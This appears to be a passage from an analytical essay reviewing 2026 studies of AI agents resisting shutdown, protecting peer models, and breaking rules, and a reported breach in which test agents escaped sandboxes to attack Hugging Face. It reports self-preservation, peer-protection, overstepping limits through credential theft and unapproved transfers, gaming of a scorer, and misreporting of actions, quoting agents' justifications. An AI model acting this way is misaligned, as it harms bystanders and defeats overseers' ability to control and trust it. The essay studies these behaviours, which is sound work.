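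Some critics thought DeepMind's post was too reassuring. They argued that a model that works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task is already doing the reasoning that theorists worried about, and that its obedience to a clear order shows only that, for now, it gives more weight to orders than to finishing. That seems right, and it is compatible with DeepMind's finding. The disagreement is about whether developers can keep writing the overriding order in advance.

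### Newer models

Tests on current models mostly find lower rates of resistance, and they also find a reason for resisting that the math test couldn't reveal. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and let the model check whether each request carried a genuine signature. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, non-compliance averaged between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on a single set, at 11.7%.

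When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32 fake shutdown requests planted in the files it was reading, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26. Some apparent resistance may therefore be caution about fake requests. But Kimi K3 once confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because its finished repair was "unsubmitted".

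A result from November 2026 is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over its findings. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model disabled a shutdown script in 40% of relevant runs without added safeguards and in 12% with them. The script was due to switch the model off only after a task was done, so the model should not have needed to disable it to finish. However, in one run the model kept working afterwards, so there may have been more to do, and the public summary doesn't give the prompts. The model showed signs of recognizing a test in 80% of the runs without added safeguards. Concordia cautions against reading intent into the behavior.

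### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Shutdown is only one obstacle to finishing a job. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents break rules to get past others, in seven tasks meant to resemble office work. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can use less computing and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval that the finance rules require. In two other tasks, the shortcut involves interfering with an automatic shutdown. Each task had eight versions, and each of ten models attempted every version three times.

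The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, so the models are less likely to have been performing for the researchers than in the blackmail study. However, a model can suspect a test without saying so.

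Comparing the versions gives better evidence about motive than the overall rate does. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Calling the task critical made no difference, and adding a threat to the agent's existence made almost none. In another pair of versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and the researchers changed only whether it was useful. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and in less than 1% when it didn't. Because both versions allowed the shortcut, this comparison can't show why agents break rules, but it does show that agents rarely take such steps without a purpose.

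From the transcripts, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real attempts to get the task done, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In the budget task, where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. Some agents also misdescribed their actions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers found no coherent planning against users' interests, but the other team still lost its credits, which makes GLM-5.1's transfer a small case of instrumental harm.

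### Protecting other models

The goal of finishing the assigned task can't fully explain shutdown resistance, however, because models sometimes spoil the task to protect another AI. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues demonstrated this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They placed a model in a fictional company and had it grade a second model's work or manage the server that held the second model's files. Doing the job properly would lead to the second model's shutdown or deletion. Nothing in the prompt asked the first model to protect the second. The first model only learned, from documents or a summary, how the two had worked together.

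All eight models in the published study protected another AI model in some runs, by inflating its grades, disabling its shutdown or copying its files to safety. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that its partner deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative partners, though less often.

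Self-preservation doesn't explain this, since the grading model was in no danger. In related tests where the model was in danger, it protected itself more when it had a partner. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs with a partner and 1% without. Overemphasis on the assigned goal doesn't explain it either. Kahn reports that in a March 2026 Google DeepMind study, scheming for self-preservation almost vanished once prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance, but Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

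Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Role-play and patterns in human writing are both possible explanations, and the prompts describe trusted partners, which could lead a model to act out a story about loyalty. Fortune (2026) quotes another suggestion from the researchers, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", alongside the more alarming "AI solidarity". A later replication helps to distinguish between those two. It confirmed that models protect trusted partners more, then replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. The samples were too small to rule out a modest preference for either, but AI solidarity doesn't explain why a model would mislead its operator to save a person's job.

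## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the dispute over future systems

The team whose cloud credits GLM-5.1 took was fictional. In July 2026, agents that were stuck on a test broke into a real company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. It did not know whose system was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He was referring to the intent of OpenAI as a company. Until late August, nobody outside OpenAI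 had a good explanation of what its models had been trying to do.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got past both restrictions. They left each other messages in an internal service that supplied software, reached the internet through it, and searched other companies' systems for help.

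OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

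The agents hoped to learn from Hugging Face's private data how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports said they wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any exercise. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. Many had exercises that could not be solved that way. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators didn't check it closely.

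The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed with the answer they already had. OpenAI concluded that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

Some of what followed works as a natural version of the remove-the-benefit test. One agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the exercises. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Another agent held a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, and it held back on ethical grounds while continuing to investigate. An agent that wanted to damage the company would have used the key. (Activity also fell because many agents stopped running at the same moment, so the overall decline proves little.)

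The breach is a case of instrumental harm, because the agents' plan depended on taking private data from Hugging Face. The agents also gave little weight to the trouble they were causing the company, which had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. That part of their behavior is closer to indifference.

However, the agents knew the rules, because the exercise instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical." But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and none tried to alert a human. At least a fifth of the agents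 in the transcripts were interested in doctoring the records of their own actions. However, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling the automated scorer, and signs of a wish to deceive people were rare and weak.

A drive to finish the assigned task doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise so that others could learn about the scorer, much as models in Potter and Song's experiments spoiled a task to protect a partner. Others treated their peers as a source of permission. One agent stopped because it thought it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate when they were trained to work in teams, and generalized this to situations where nobody had told them to. Their talk of a "swarm"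 and "sacrifice" sounds like science fiction, and role-play may have shaped it, though nobody has tested that.

### Five readings of the breach

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought the system had cheated simply to complete its task, not to rebel. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hobbhahn replied in the same article that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The later findings support Hobbhahn, since OpenAI had asked for a flag obtained in a particular way, and the agents knew that.

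Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, went further than Woodward. His *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (2026) argued that getting around restrictions and hacking servers is exactly what systems built for ExploitGym do. He called malicious intent a "nonsensical notion" for language models because of their "static architecture", apparently meaning that a model doesn't change as it runs, and he blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. Newport wrote a month before the investigators published, and the attack was less routine than he thought. A static architecture also doesn't rule out malice. A model whose internal settings are fixed can still behave consistently, and these agents kept notes, divided up work and pursued shared plans for days. If one had consistently sought to hurt people, its fixed settings would not have made it safe, so the case against malice has to rest on how the agents behaved.

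Marcus also blamed OpenAI. In a PBS NewsHour segment by Brangham and Norris on 31 August, he read out the "arguably unauthorized" passage and asked why no monitoring system had reacted to it. OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. "You can't just tell them, don't cause harm to humans" and have them understand it, Marcus said of the models. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply to the paperclip story, which relied on a future machine having common sense and a basic rule against harm. It also doesn't fit the transcripts very well, because the agents could state the rule and apply it correctly to what they were doing, and most of them carried on. Marcus could answer that stating a rule isn't the same as understanding it. But a system that recognizes a rule and overrides it needs a different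 remedy from one that doesn't understand it.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), who write on technology policy, object to the word "rogue" because it protects the company. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* lists the warnings that OpenAI missed. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access on 26 May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, and they decided that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the service hosting the board, and two days later they restarted the tests. At least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI have come to light since. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should start from the company's decisions, since a model's outputs don't reflect any intent or knowledge of its own.

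They are right about responsibility, but that conclusion doesn't depend on their view of the models. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite whatever the dog intended. Managers' decisions also can't explain why, under the same conditions, one agent called the attack unethical and left while hundreds of others joined it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has warned about AI for years, accepts most of the mitigating facts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he grants that a hacking test suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and that its containment may have been poor. He also accepts that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, but he argues that "that's how misalignment was always going to work", as in the paperclip story, where the AI was also following instructions.

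OpenAI's own follow-up makes the mitigating facts more important than Alexander allowed. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. In a new test, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. A settled wish to attack other companies would probably have persisted when the instructions changed. But Alexander's point doesn't depend on such a wish, and it still holds after the later correction about the answers, because the agents attacked a bystander in order to pass a test.

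He also asked whether the AI would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest route. The transcripts contain a partial answer. One agent proposed politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be manipulation. A second agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the idea. The same group was breaking into servers at the time, so any restraint they had was inconsistent.

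### From no malice to little danger

People draw opposite conclusions about future systems from this evidence. The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Today's AI systems have no settled wish to hurt people.
2. The systems that follow will be like them in this respect.
3. A system that doesn't want to hurt people is not much of a danger to them.
4. So future systems will not be much of a danger.

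Newport comes close to making this argument when he tells readers that AIs aren't going rogue and that most people have little to worry about personally. Marcus doesn't make it, because he expects harm from reckless companies and weak oversight.

The claim about today's systems is fairly well supported, although emergent misalignment is an exception. The claim that later systems will be similar is weaker, since small changes in training can produce hostile behavior that the developer didn't foresee. But the argument fails mainly at the third step, because the break-in at Hugging Face did damage even though it involved no apparent wish to hurt anyone.

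Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has never relied on AI malice. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*), and Yudkowsky founded it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with aims that nobody chose. In their account, a system far more capable than humans would use energy and raw materials for those aims, and people would die as a side effect of its indifference. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival, which is instrumental harm.

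This defeats the reassuring argument, but it doesn't establish that extinction is likely. For that, such a system must also have aims reaching far beyond any task, seek control over the world to achieve them, and be able to succeed against people trying to stop it. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker dispute these premises, Marcus because he thinks nobody has explained how extinction would happen. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that being skilled doesn't make a system want power. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and Pinker thinks such forecasts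 are far-fetched.

The breach supports part of each side's argument. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, but a system can seek power without that desire because power is useful for its task. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, a goal nobody had given them. Pinker also argued in 2018 that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would not be stupid enough to misread what people had asked it to do. The agents misread the scorer, but they understood that OpenAI hadn't authorized the attack and went ahead anyway.

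However, the agents sought access only because they expected it to help them pass a test, and the coordinating agent stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it no longer looked useful. This is very different from having a lasting goal to which the whole world would be an obstacle. Breaking into one company's servers for a weekend is also little evidence of how an AI could cause extinction. Marcus and Pinker reasonably object to this gap in the argument, but the gap is not a reason to think that the danger is small.

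### From instrumental harm to worse harm

The worried argument starts from what agents already do:

1. Today's agents sometimes harm others as a means to a goal.
2. They do so because companies train them to succeed at tasks.
3. Developers will not get rid of this tendency before agents become much more capable.
4. A more capable agent with the same tendency can do more harm.
5. So future agents will do worse harm than today's.

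*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, questioned the evidence for claims like the first one. It compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers concluded from striking anecdotes that the animals had learned language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied or responded to the trainers. The paper argued that research on scheming had the same weaknesses, because it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and used words such as "intends" and "wants" without showing that they applied.

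The critique dates from July 2025, and some later work has met its standards. Anthropic's labeling experiment and *Instrumental Choices* both changed one feature at a time and compared the rates. The breach addresses a different part of the critique, because no researcher invented the victim to see whether a model would misbehave, and the behavior of 700 agents is more than an anecdote. It is weaker evidence about causes, since no second group of agents faced the same exercises with one thing changed. Mentalistic language also remains a problem. Wijk and colleagues write of "altruism" and "excitement", and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. There is therefore good evidence that agents do harm as a means, but weaker evidence about what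 drives them.

Alexander answers that training drives them. Models that work as agents learn to imitate human text, and they also learn from training that rewards success at coding, hacking and other tasks. He thinks this training gives them goals at three levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat whatever has worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident has the best evidence for this. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. This fits Alexander's account, especially the part about repeating what has worked.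 The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had trained a second model without those rewards and shown that it stayed within bounds. If the agents were seeking task success, it is also hard to explain why some gave up their own chance of passing, unless training in teams had rewarded them for helping other agents.

Retraining is the main reason to doubt that the tendency will last. After Anthropic changed its training, newer Claude models stopped blackmailing in its original test. OpenAI now rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which addresses a direct cause of the breach. Alexander's explanation gives grounds for some hope as well as worry, because if instrumental harm comes from training, better training should reduce it.

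But these successes mostly concern failures the developer already knew about. OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it had observed before July, and that the remaining ones had grown more complex as the models improved. The failure rate on an old test can fall while rarer and more serious failures occur elsewhere. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a rare failure can happen often, and it can spread through a shared message board.

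The claim that ability makes the harm worse is the easiest to support. OpenAI illustrates cheating with a decade-old boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That agent hurt nobody. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing a score, but they could break into a company.

More capable agents may also be better at following instructions, and companies can use more capable models to watch them. How much harm an agent does will depend partly on whether there are things it won't do to reach a goal, and the breach provides little evidence about that. One agent vetoed the email to a dataset's owner and another chose not to delete machines, but these were single cases, and the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances.
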